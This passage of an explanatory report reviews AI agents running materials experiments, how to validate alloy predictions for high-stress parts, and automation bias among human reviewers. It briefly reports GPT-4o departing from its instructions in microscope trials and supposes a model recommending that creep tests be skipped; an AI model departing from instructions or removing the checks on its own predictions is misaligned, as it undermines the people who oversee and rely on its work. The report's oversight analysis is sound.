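A model that predicts poorly might still carry out instructions well. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests of this in atomic layer deposition, which grows films a fraction of a nanometre at a time. The reactor lets in one gas, which reacts with the surface until no free sites remain. It then flushes out the excess, lets in a second gas and flushes again. The operator has to choose the gases, the number of cycles and how long each of the four steps in a cycle lasts.

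In one set of tasks, the agent was given explicit instructions, such as to run ten cycles of two named gases, and had to produce the matching command. In 30 other tasks, it was told only what film to make, such as ten cycles of alumina, and had to work out which gases to use. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Model | Explicit instruction | Desired film only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
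| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average of nine models | 0.96 | 0.82 |

An agent could fail by writing a command in the wrong format, choosing the wrong gas channel or entering the wrong numbers. The models did worse on processes with few publications and on unusual chemistry. Newer models exist, and the scores apply only to one reactor's interface, but the pattern is consistent with MatScope in that translating a complete instruction is easier than supplying missing details.

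In another test, agents had to find the shortest gas doses that would still cover the surface in a simulated reactor. Doses that are too short leave gaps, and doses that are too long waste gas and time. The agents ran each case ten times. They almost always reported success, and the film growth was close to the maximum. But the recommended times varied considerably even from the same starting point, and the agents explored the settings in different orders. A single run therefore gives a workable recipe, but not necessarily the best one. Yanguas-Gil also identifies an open question about how much an agent's behaviour changes when someone rewords the request.

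An earlier study with real equipment suggests that the wording of a prompt can greatly affect an agent's performance. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected four models to an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The agents had 100 tasks, from setting scan parameters to capturing an image and calculating surface roughness. GPT-4o succeeded in 65% of trials and GPT-3.5 in 33%. GPT-4o scored 88% on tasks that needed only the microscope's documentation, but 33% on image analysis alone and 23% on tasks that combined the two. Small changes to the prompt's structure substantially changed GPT-4o's performance.

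GPT-4o's most common failure was faulty code (21.7%), followed by departures from the instructions (15%). GPT-3.5 also often handed the task to the wrong agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done better than the others on written questions about materials, but it failed about half of the microscope tasks. All four models are now old, so these rates are out of date. But scores on the written questions did not predict laboratory performance, which is still a good reason to test an agent on the instrument it will operate.

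An experiment may not finish even when its commands are correct. According to R&D World, the language-model system AutoLabs loaded its instructions into the equipment for four of five test experiments, but the robot fully completed only two.

### What to approve, limit and review

People cannot approve every movement of a robot. They need to approve a choice beforehand only if it changes what a result means, introduces a new hazard or cannot be undone. Software can keep routine choices within set limits, and people can review the rest afterwards.

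| Choice | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the campaign and test method | Approval | Highest yield strength at 200 °C, with a minimum ductility |
| New chemical, alloy family or instrument | Approval | Adding magnesium powder, which can ignite |
| Change of search range or algorithm | Approval | Allowing ageing times beyond 24 hours |
| Step that cannot be undone | Approval | Breaking the last sample from a batch |
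| Temperature, force, gas flow | Fixed limit | The furnace refuses any setting above 220 °C |
| Total samples, hours and cost | Fixed limit | The campaign stops after 60 samples |
| Next recipe within the limits | Review afterwards | A log of each recipe and the reason for it |
| Plots, summaries and explanations | Review before anyone relies on them | A claim that longer ageing caused the gain |

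The limits have to be enforced by the instrument or by the software between it and the model. Instructions in the prompt are not enough, since GPT-4o departed from its instructions in a noticeable share of trials. Giving the agent few commands also helps. The deposition reactor accepted a small set of operations in a fixed format, whereas the microscope ran whatever Python code the model wrote. Totals need limits too, because a series of individually permitted commands can still do harm. For example, ten one-hour treatments at a permitted temperature add up to ten hours, which may ruin the sample.

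If people review results only after a campaign ends, an early error can affect many later experiments, because the agent uses each result to choose the next one. If the fifth sample has the wrong label and nobody checks until the sixtieth, the agent may have chosen 55 experiments using bad data. A person could instead check the first few results and then, for example, every tenth one while the campaign is running.

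### Approval at each step or an alert when progress stops

*ALKEMIE Agent* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built around user approval. It runs calculations on materials, not physical experiments, but its procedure would also suit a laboratory. When a user asks for a material's thermal conductivity, the agent checks for missing information, then proposes a method and a program. It waits for the user to confirm, and checks that the necessary files exist before it starts. If a calculation fails, the agent collects the error messages and suggests a correction for the user to review. It can call only registered tools, and it records each request, file and result in order. Huang and colleagues want the main assumptions visible before a run because a different program or accuracy setting can change the physical meaning of the result.

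The Argonne–Chicago adviser, which monitors experiments while the loop runs, is a set of statistical tools inspired by software for stock traders. Dai and colleagues do not describe it as a language model. After each experiment, it updates several measures of the trend, compares prediction models and estimates which settings matter most. The University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* explains that the adviser alerts researchers when performance declines, and they decide whether to change anything.

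Results for the polymer films improved for 12 experiments and then levelled off. The adviser flagged this and suggested switching to a random forest, a prediction model that averages many decision trees. The researchers did so and also narrowed the search range. They were measuring how easily charge moves through a film multiplied by how much charge it stores. About 20 experiments later, the best film scored 1,275 on this measure, 150% more than a film made by the usual method, spin-coating.

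Most of the 150% improvement over spin-coating cannot be credited to the adviser. The final score was 50% above the best of the 21 starting films and about 30% above the best film before the switch. These percentages imply scores of about 510 for spin-coating, 850 for the best starting film and 980 for the best film before the switch. The new coating method had therefore already produced a film that scored two-thirds higher than spin-coating before any algorithm chose a recipe.

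The study had a partial control, in which the researchers also continued with the original prediction model. Its results kept falling. This supports the change of model, but it does not show what the researchers would have done without the adviser. They might have noticed the plateau themselves. Dai and colleagues report no separate campaign without the adviser, and the comparison comes from one polymer.

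The two forms of supervision catch different problems.

| Problem | Approval before each step | Alert when progress declines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption in the plan | A person can catch it before the run | Noticed only if results get worse |
| Search stuck among mediocre recipes | Noticed only if someone follows the trend | Caught |
| Command that would damage the instrument | Caught if the person understands the command | Too late |
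| Strength tester that reads 10% high | Missed | Missed |

The last row matters most for a high-stress part. A faulty tester makes progress look better, so it triggers no alert, and a person reviewing the plan may not catch the problem because the plan itself may be sensible. Only a separate measurement, such as a reference sample of known strength in each batch, would reveal the fault.

Approval also takes time. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day. Approving 25 recipes at five minutes each would take about two hours a day. A laboratory can avoid this by having people approve the campaign and its limits, letting the loop choose recipes within those limits, and using alerts for plateaus and faults. At Radical AI, people still take part in the tensile tests and guide the analysis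 of results. Any alloy for a high-stress part would also need formal qualification tests.

### The A-Lab's claimed new compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic compounds from powders. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* outlines its steps. Calculations select a target compound, machine learning suggests a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and a program identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. If the recipe fails, an algorithm proposes another. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that when a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert.

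No such alert goes out when the program misidentifies a compound. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside researchers then questioned whether the compounds were new and whether the diffraction patterns proved that the laboratory had made them.

X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers of atoms a distance d apart at an angle θ that satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ

The pattern therefore shows the spacings between layers, and the strength of each peak gives some information about the atoms in them. Two compounds with the same arrangement and nearly the same spacing can be hard to tell apart. With a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 Å (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), increasing the spacing from 2.000 to 2.004 Å moves the peak by only about 0.1 degrees on the usual scale. A sample that sits slightly too high in the instrument can cause a similar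 shift. If two elements can swap places in the crystal, a known compound in which they are mixed may also look much like a new one in which they are ordered.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction*, published in *Nature*, that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-examined the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed the program's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes. They could not tell from diffraction alone whether the other four compounds were present, so they removed those from the count. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which presumably explains why the total fell from 41 to 40. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

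On this evidence, the program identified most of the compounds correctly, and the robots did make them. But the original evidence did not support one in ten identifications, and a claim of novelty needed a search of earlier work, which the laboratory's own database could not replace. The same team did the first re-examination using the same patterns, so the reviewers' check was more independent. For an alloy, an engineer could ask a second laboratory to measure the composition and examine the structure with an electron microscope. A misidentified product matters even if nobody uses it, because the loop will use the wrong label as a fact about the recipe.

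### The claim of 44% more materials

Rock-Torcivia's January 2026 article repeated the claim that researchers with AI assistance make 44% more material discoveries. It attributed the figure to Cypris, which Buntz describes as a seller of research-intelligence software (*How Cypris evolved from selling patent reports to agentic R&D intelligence*, 2026).

The same figure appeared, in nearly the same words, in a preprint that an MIT economics doctoral student posted in November 2024. The preprint also claimed 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. After a confidential review, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the preprint, added that nobody should rely on its findings.

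The article cites no study for Cypris's 44% figure, but the preprint is very likely the source, because the number and wording match and no other study with that result has come to light. Even if it is not, the figure has no usable evidence behind it. MIT did not publish details of what was wrong with the preprint, and its statement does not show that AI fails to help researchers. A laboratory could test whether an agent helps by running comparable campaigns with and without it, on the same budget, and counting only the materials that an independent measurement confirms.

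## Testing materials for high-stress service

An independent measurement can confirm that a new alloy is as strong as a model predicted. It takes many more tests to find out whether a part made of that alloy will last for years close to its limit, in heat, under repeated loads, and with welds and hidden flaws.

### How small errors grow near the limit

No two parts have exactly the same strength or carry exactly the same load. Suppose the strength of a series of parts averages 500 MPa with a standard deviation of 25 MPa, and the stress averages 400 MPa with a standard deviation of 20 MPa. Both follow bell curves and are independent. A part fails if its stress exceeds its strength. The gap between the two averages 100 MPa, and its standard deviation is

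√(25² + 20²) = 32 MPa

A part therefore fails only if its gap is more than 3.12 standard deviations below the average, which has a probability of 0.09%, or about one part in 1,100. If a model took the strength from the wrong heat treatment and the true average is 450 MPa, the average gap shrinks to 50 MPa, or 1.56 standard deviations. This 10% error in strength makes failure 66 times as likely, raising the probability to 5.9%, or about one part in 17.

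If the average stress were only 250 MPa, the same error would hardly matter, because the calculated probability would stay below one in a billion. Nobody should take such a small figure literally, though.

In some design methods, the designer sets a maximum failure probability and looks for the cheapest design that stays below it. Jiang, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Generative Reliability-Based Design Optimization Using In-Context Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3 propose such designs and used a statistical interpolation method to help estimate the probabilities. In three case studies, this approach found acceptable designs about as quickly as a conventional search algorithm. It still depends on the averages and standard deviations that somebody enters. A design that just meets a limit of 0.1% on paper can easily have a failure probability many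 times higher if the strength entered is 10% too high.

Fatigue is even more sensitive to stress. Over a wide range, the number of cycles to failure often follows Basquin's relation, a power law:

life = A / stressᵇ

With an exponent b of 10, a 10% higher stress divides the fatigue life by 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, so a part meant to last a million cycles lasts about 386,000. In the earlier example of a rounded bend, the coarse mesh gave a stress of 176 MPa instead of 224 MPa. An engineer who used the 176 MPa figure would overestimate the fatigue life by a factor of 11.

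The exponent relating fatigue life to stress has to come from tests on the material itself, because a curve can be right at one stress and badly wrong at another. In one problem from Dong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 could search the literature before estimating fatigue lives at two stresses. At 450 MPa, it revised its estimate from 150,000 to 100,000 cycles, close to the measured 106,000. At 200 MPa, it kept its estimate of 3,000,000 cycles, four times the measured 740,000. The related tests it found used a different ratio of lowest to highest load. If both measured lives lie on one power law, the exponent is about 2.4, while the model's two estimates imply 4.2.

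For creep, engineers often use the Larson–Miller relation, which links the temperature T in kelvins to the time t in hours before the metal breaks under a given stress:

P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

P stays the same if the stress does, and C is usually close to 20. A part that lasts 10,000 hours at 900 K has P = 900 × (20 + 4) = 21,600. At 920 K,

log₁₀ t = 21,600 / 920 − 20 = 3.48, so t is about 3,000 hours

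A 2% rise in absolute temperature cuts the part's life from nearly fourteen months to four. If a design brief gives the temperature of the surrounding gas but the metal is 20 K hotter, the part will break far too early even if every later step is correct.

### What the tests must cover

Each way of failing needs its own test, in conditions that match the service.

| Subject | Test | Conditions to match | Misleading shortcut |
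|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Load specimens repeatedly at several stresses until they break | Surface finish, temperature, ratio of lowest to highest load | Leaving out specimens that did not break |
| Creep | Hold specimens under steady load in a furnace | Stress, temperature, duration | Short tests so hot that the metal's structure changes |
| Crack growth | Measure how far a crack advances with each cycle | Load range, crack size, surrounding gas or liquid | Using the growth rate for cracks of another size |
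| Corrosion under stress | Load specimens while they are in the service liquid or gas | Chemistry, temperature, rate of loading | Testing the load and the corrosion separately |
| Joints | Load welded, bolted or glued samples | Joining procedure, thickness, direction of load | Using the strength of the unjoined metal |
| Manufacturing defects | Scan and break samples from normal production | Machine, batch, position in the part | Testing only specimens from one good batch |

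How an analysis treats unbroken specimens can change a fatigue result considerably. Suppose a laboratory tests ten specimens. Six break after an average of 2 million cycles, and the laboratory stops testing the other four, still intact, at 10 million. Leaving out the four gives an average life of 2 million cycles, and counting them as failures at 10 million gives 5.2 million. Both figures are wrong, because the test shows only that the four would have lasted longer than 10 million cycles. *Machine Learning for Structural Steels* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical methods that use this information. If a language model writes the program that fits the fatigue curve, the engineer should check how the program handles unbroken specimens.

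A test has to apply corrosion and stress together because the combination can crack a metal that withstands either alone. Wei and colleagues also warn against relying on an average corrosion rate. A steel plate may lose very little thickness overall but still have a few deep pits where a fatigue crack can start.

Welding changes the metal and leaves stress in the joint as it cools. The joint's fatigue life then depends on factors such as the curvature at the edge of the weld, the size of any defects and the treatment after welding. A language model given only the alloy's name has none of this information.

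Defects also make large parts weaker than small specimens. Suppose a specimen has a 1% chance of containing a pore large enough to start a crack. If pores are scattered at random, a part with 100 times the volume has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Most specimens would give excellent results even though most parts would contain a dangerous pore. Design allowables for the bulk metal do not solve this problem if the part is made by a different process.

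The test plan should also state how many melts and production runs the specimens come from, because testing thirty specimens from one melt gives little information about the next melt.

### From small specimens to the whole part

Engineers usually start with small specimens, then test elements, which reproduce one detail of the design, and finally test the complete component. The square beam from the earlier material choice, which carries 2,000 N at 200 °C for 5,000 hours, would go through these levels:

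| Level | Example | Typical number | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Small rods cut from several batches of bar, tested at 200 °C | Dozens or more | The property and how much it varies |
| Element | The fixed end of the beam with its bolts | A few | The effect of holes, joints and local stress |
| Component | The whole beam in its real mounting, loaded and heated | One or two | Whether everything works together |

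Tests cost more at each level, so it makes sense to find a weak alloy by testing a rod rather than a finished machine. The engineer should predict each result before the test, using data from the level below. If the engineer predicts from the specimen data that the bolted end will carry 6,000 N and it breaks at 4,000 N, the calculation is missing something, and the engineer should find out what before testing the whole beam.

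Component tests cannot make up for missing specimen tests. If one beam survives, the method used earlier for error-free tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that more than 5% of such beams would survive. Engineers therefore have to estimate the variation between beams from tests of specimens and elements. Component tests are valuable because they can reveal a failure nobody thought to calculate, such as a mounting that bends and shifts the load to one bolt.

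Testing at a higher load gives more information from the same part. With a fatigue exponent of 10, a component that survives one planned lifetime at 10% above the service load has withstood the equivalent of about 2.6 lifetimes at the service load. This works only if the extra load does not change how the part fails. If it makes the metal yield around a hole, for instance, the part may behave differently from one in normal service.

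### What a model can contribute to a test plan

A language model can read the brief for the beam and prompt the engineer to check whether the machine vibrates. If it does, a test plan that covers only steady load would also need fatigue tests. The model can also find published tests on similar alloys, suggest test stresses and temperatures, draft the program that analyses the results, and propose which of ten candidates to test first.

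A model may choose the right candidate even when its predicted values are wrong. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which Fable chose the correct heat treatment for an alloy, although it acknowledged that its predicted strengths for that treatment fell below the required minimum. Its choice would have led a team to test the right alloy condition, which the predicted strengths alone would have ruled out.

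A wrong prediction also does much less harm in a test schedule than in a design. If a laboratory relied on Fable's estimate of 3,000,000 cycles for a test at 50 cycles a second, it would book the fatigue machine for almost 17 hours. The specimen would break after about four, and the machine would be free for the rest of the booking. If an engineer instead used that estimate to set a part's replacement date, the part would break after a quarter of its planned life.

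Some of a model's failures can show where tests are needed. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a model gives the same yield strength for many different steels, the repetition can be a sign that it has no useful information about them. Those steels are good candidates for measurement.

The model should be allowed to add tests to the plan but not to remove them, because the tests are meant to check its predictions. If it suggests skipping the creep tests because the alloy "performs well at high temperature", an engineer needs to find measurements at the right stress, temperature and duration before agreeing.

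### Predictions for unfamiliar alloys

Several recent studies show that predictions become much less accurate for alloys unlike those already tested. Most of these studies concern specialised predictors that an agent could call, not language models answering from memory.

*SteelAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model coordinates steel predictors. It includes a test of two conventional machine-learning methods, gradient boosting and CatBoost, on the tensile strength of up to 1,636 steels and conditions. Accuracy is given by

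R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse than that. The table shows what happened when the test kept different groups of data out of training. Errors are root-mean-square errors.

| Data kept out of training | R², gradient boosting | Error | R², CatBoost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
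| Randomly chosen records | 0.86 | 114 MPa | 0.86 | 113 MPa |
| Whole steel grades | 0.67 | 175 MPa | 0.70 | 165 MPa |
| Whole families of steel | 0.11 | 218 MPa | 0.35 | 186 MPa |
| Whole data sources | 0.17 | 277 MPa | 0.11 | 287 MPa |

With a random split, the training data often include a steel nearly identical to one in the test, so the predictor can do well without having learned how composition and treatment affect strength. The third row of the table is the relevant one for a new family of steel. In eight of the twelve families reported, CatBoost did worse than guessing the family's mean. More data helped, but predictions were still less accurate for new grades than for randomly selected records.

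Even the predictions in the best row are not accurate enough for a part near its limit. Their typical error is 114 MPa, which is larger than the 100 MPa gap between average stress and average strength in the earlier example. The R² is as high as 0.86 because the steels in the dataset differ so much in strength.

The same drop appears in studies of joints and fatigue. For spot-welded titanium, *Prediction and Optimization of Load-Bearing Capacity in Resistance Spot Welded Titanium Joints* reports that the error in one dataset tripled, from 0.075 to 0.223 kN, when the predictor was tested on new combinations of welding current and time. *Filter-Coupled Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression for S–N Curve Prediction*, a study of glass-fibre plastics, notes that the R² reported for published fatigue models is often 0.85 to 0.99, but that it falls to 0.1 or less for some models when whole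 specimens or conditions are excluded from training. The paper's own model had an R² of 0.65 in such a test, which is respectable but far below the values usually reported.

One cause is that some predictors, such as random forests, average values from their training data, so they can never predict a strength above the highest one in that data. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) trained several methods on the hardness of two steels and tested them on a third. When the third was harder than both, only ridge regression, which essentially extends a straight line, followed the increase, with an error of 12.3%. However, two steels are very little data, and ridge regression would fail as badly as the other methods where the real trend isn't linear.

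Another cause is that very few measurements exist under extreme conditions. *Composition design of refractory compositionally complex alloys using machine learning models* (2026) collected 530 yield strengths for alloys meant for extreme heat, but only six came from tests above 1,500 K. The researchers used a physical formula to extend the data up to 2,000 K and included the calculated values in both training and validation. This is a reasonable way to start a search for alloys. But where the validation data come from the formula, good accuracy only shows that the model agrees with the formula, so researchers still need to run tensile tests at high temperature.

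A trend can also stop holding when the metal's internal structure changes. In *Trustworthy Multimodal Attention Framework for Creep Rupture Life Prediction Under Data‐Scarce Conditions*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted how long samples of the nickel alloy IN718 would last at 650 °C and 690 MPa. Their model used composition, heat treatment and microscope images, and its average error on ordinary test samples was 6%. For two new heat treatments, at 980 and 990 °C, the errors were 4.4% and 3.3%. After treatment at 1,000 °C, the model predicted 42.4 hours but the sample lasted 50.3, an error of about 16%. Near that temperature, particles that help hold the metal's grains in place had almost completely dissolved.

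The error was on the safe side, and the model's uncertainty estimate rose for that sample, which is a useful warning. But all the tests used one temperature and one stress, and Lv and colleagues do not claim that the model works at other temperatures or stresses. This sample also broke after two days, and a part designed for 10,000 hours has to last 200 times as long.

### When extrapolation works

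*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) distinguishes between extending a trend within familiar chemistry and making predictions for materials with different bonding or structure. Its method did well in the first case but made larger errors in the second. The study predicted the energies of compounds rather than the strength of alloys, but the distinction helps explain several good results in alloy research.

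*Accelerating the Design of Resorbable Magnesium Alloys* (2026) reports predicted yield strengths of 243 and 150 MPa for two alloys from outside its dataset. The measured values were 246 and 152 MPa. Both are magnesium-zinc-manganese alloys, and the study presents the result as success with new compositions within that alloy system. The result does not show how accurate the predictions would be for other alloy systems.

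*Data‐Driven Fatigue Prediction of Superalloys* reports an error of 4% in the fatigue stress of GH4169, a nickel superalloy close to IN718. The study also tested its model on 11 sets of data from outside the training set, a stronger check than a random split. However, if fatigue life varies with the inverse tenth power of stress, a 4% error in stress changes the predicted number of cycles by a factor of about 1.5.

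The choice of what to predict can also improve accuracy. In *Accelerating the Measurement of Fatigue Crack Growth*, a simple neural network that predicted crack length directly was inaccurate on the second half of a test, which it was not trained on. Two versions that learned from the increases in crack length between measurements stayed close to the experimental results. Such a method might shorten a crack-growth test, provided the first half of the curve comes from the material being tested.

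Conventional formulas also become unreliable outside the tested range. Suppose a laboratory wants to confirm a creep life of 10,000 hours at 900 K without waiting fourteen months. With C = 20, the Larson–Miller relation predicts that the same specimen will last 316 hours at 960 K, and it does. But if the correct constant for this alloy is 15, the result at 960 K means

log₁₀ t = 960 × (15 + 2.5) / 900 − 15 = 3.67, or about 4,600 hours at 900 K

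The short test matched the prediction exactly, but the part would last less than half as long as planned. Tests at several temperatures would show that the constant is wrong, and a few long tests near 900 K would show whether the relation holds around that temperature.

An engineer who receives a prediction can therefore ask how its makers tested it. Wei and colleagues use four levels:

1. a random split of one dataset;
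2. separate melts, specimens, publications or production periods;
3. another laboratory, manufacturer or grade of steel;
4. industrial production, full-scale tests or monitoring in service.

They found that tests across manufacturers, laboratories and real structures are still limited, and concluded that models with only internal validation should not replace established physical models or design rules. For welded sheet metal, *Toward Intelligent Fatigue Management of Welded Metal Sheet Structures* adds that a reported accuracy applies only to the conditions tested, including the material, welding procedure and specimen shape. A prediction at the first level can help choose which alloy to test, but it does not justify skipping a test on a new alloy.

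### An air-intake elbow that softened

It can be hard to tell whether an AI recommendation caused a failure in service. The broken part shows which material failed and usually how, but only the design record can show whether a model suggested that material. One accident, which did not involve AI as far as the investigation shows, illustrates how a plausible figure for a material can get past checks.

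AAIB (2026), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a home-built Cozy Mk IV aircraft that lost engine power while approaching Gloucestershire Airport in March 2025. It landed short of the runway and hit an antenna array. The pilot had minor injuries, and the aircraft was destroyed. A 3D-printed plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened and collapsed, which cut off most of the air.

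The owner at the time of installation had bought the elbow at an air show in the United States. He understood from the seller that the plastic, ABS with carbon fibre, had a glass transition temperature (the point at which a hard plastic turns soft) of 105 °C. The aircraft's plans specified glass fibre with an epoxy resin whose transition temperature was 84 °C. Since 105 is higher than 84, he concluded that the printed elbow was suitable. After the accident, investigators tested two samples from the elbow and measured transition temperatures of 52.8 and 54.0 °C.

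The comparison was logical, but the 105 °C figure did not apply to the plastic in the elbow. A language model given the same two figures would probably have reached the same conclusion. The comparison also left out that the elbow in the plans had a section of aluminium tube at its inlet, which would have supported it when hot, and the printed one did not. The AAIB gives no measured temperature for the engine compartment, so a plastic with a true value of 105 °C might still have failed.

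The Light Aircraft Association approved the modified fuel system in 2022 after flight tests, but never assessed the elbow because it was missing from the parts list. Testing the complete aircraft did not expose the problem, and the system had run for 37 hours when the elbow collapsed. Investigators found the low softening temperature by heating two small samples, a test that somebody could have done before fitting the elbow.

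## Reviewing recommendations so that errors are caught

The aircraft owner compared two softening temperatures correctly, but one of the figures was wrong for his part. A reviewer who only repeated the comparison would have agreed with him. Reviewers catch an error only if they check the figure or step that contains it, and a machine's recommendation influences what they check.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

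Automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a typical strength of 503 MPa as a design allowable. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if a model lists five risks for a shelf bracket but omits the wall screws, an engineer working through the list may never think about the screws.

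Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and found both in experts as well as novices. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. They explain both errors mainly by attention, which people withdraw from a machine's work when other tasks compete for it.

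Experience reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

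Other evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The four studies that found no bias all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also used such experts, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. An engineer reviewing a part for a real machine may therefore do better than the participants in the laboratory studies, but the radiologists' results show that expertise does not guarantee careful checking.

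### Explanations that raise acceptance

A language model can give a fluent argument for any recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI. The study recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Some workers saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

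On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, the AI got 84%, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence got 89%. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they got 88%, which is not a significant difference. The explanation improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the average. The law questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

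Judging a beer review took about 17 seconds and required no expertise, so the size of these effects does not carry over to engineering. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises later experiments, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. That condition probably applies in engineering too. For example, an engineer can redo a bending calculation in a minute, but has no similarly easy way to check a paragraph on why an alloy "performs well in demanding environments".

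### Experiments with engineers, developers and physicians

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in a language model's materials recommendations and counted how many engineers caught them. The closest engineering study used simulated advice rather than a language model's. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 participants, mostly engineering students, to choose the better of two jet engine brackets 30 times. Participants saw each bracket's mass and deformation beside a suggestion. Where one bracket was better, the suggestion was right 71% of the time.

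When one bracket was better overall, participants relied on the advice too little. The 33 people in the first experiment typically followed it in 57% of these choices. They chose correctly in 83% of cases when the advice was wrong but in only 73% when it was right, so they rejected more than a quarter of the good suggestions. When neither bracket was better overall, they followed an arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time. The other 57 participants, who also had to weigh manufacturing time, followed arbitrary suggestions about as often as expected by chance. Showing half of them a similar design as an explanation had no detectable effect. People can therefore rely too much or too little on the same adviser, depending on whether the numbers beside its suggestion show which option is better.

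Smaller observations also suggest that some designers over-rely on AI. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), an experienced gear designer simply accepted an AI tool's top pick, and was unsure what to do when the tool rated all the options equally. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), designers using software that generates part shapes often failed to produce a feasible part on their first attempt, although they knew the design task and CAD tools. Common mistakes included incomplete loads and poorly specified materials, which a reviewer who inspects only the finished shape could miss.

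The clearest evidence on how reviewers handle a model's omissions comes from software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 professional developers review them. Some developers started from a review written by GPT-4, which listed 42% of the planted faults on average. They ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without one. If they had also found half of the 58% that GPT-4 missed, their total would have been about 71%. Instead, they mostly looked at the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. They also saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code. Newer models would list more faults, but their lists could narrow reviewers' search just as much.

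A trial reported by NEJM Clinician tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians. The 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The control group's advice was free of errors, while the researchers had inserted serious errors into the other group's. Physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning, although all had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Diagnosis differs from materials selection, but the result agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training does not prevent automation bias.

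### A review procedure

Each step below has some support from other fields, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure with engineers. Suppose a model recommends a 30 mm square bar of 7075-T6 for the room-temperature beam that carries 2,000 N, with a required factor of safety of 1.5 and a design allowable of 469 MPa.

The reviewer makes an estimate from the brief before seeing the recommendation. The beam formula gives a side of about 27 mm, so 30 mm is plausible and 20 mm would not be. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its answer. Tufano and colleagues similarly propose showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. An estimate catches only large errors, and it would not reveal that the recommendation used a typical strength instead of the allowable.

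Next, the reviewer opens the sources before reading the model's argument. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources discouraged people from accepting incorrect ones. But in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists judging models' answers in their own fields overlooked the citations, probably because they had little time and did not know that models invent citations. The review form should therefore require the table and row in which the reviewer found each value.

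The third step is to find the assumption that would change the decision if it were wrong. For each input, the reviewer calculates how much the value can change before the bar fails the requirement, and compares that with the plausible error in the value.

| Input | Value used | Bar fails the requirement at | Plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 2,000 N | 2,800 N | A machine that starts with a jolt could double it |
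| Temperature | 20 °C | The alloy's 200 °C limit or lower | A hot engine nearby |
| Yield strength | 469 MPa | 333 MPa | About 406 MPa if the bar is really T73 |
| Side of the bar | 30 mm | 26.8 mm | A few tenths of a millimetre |

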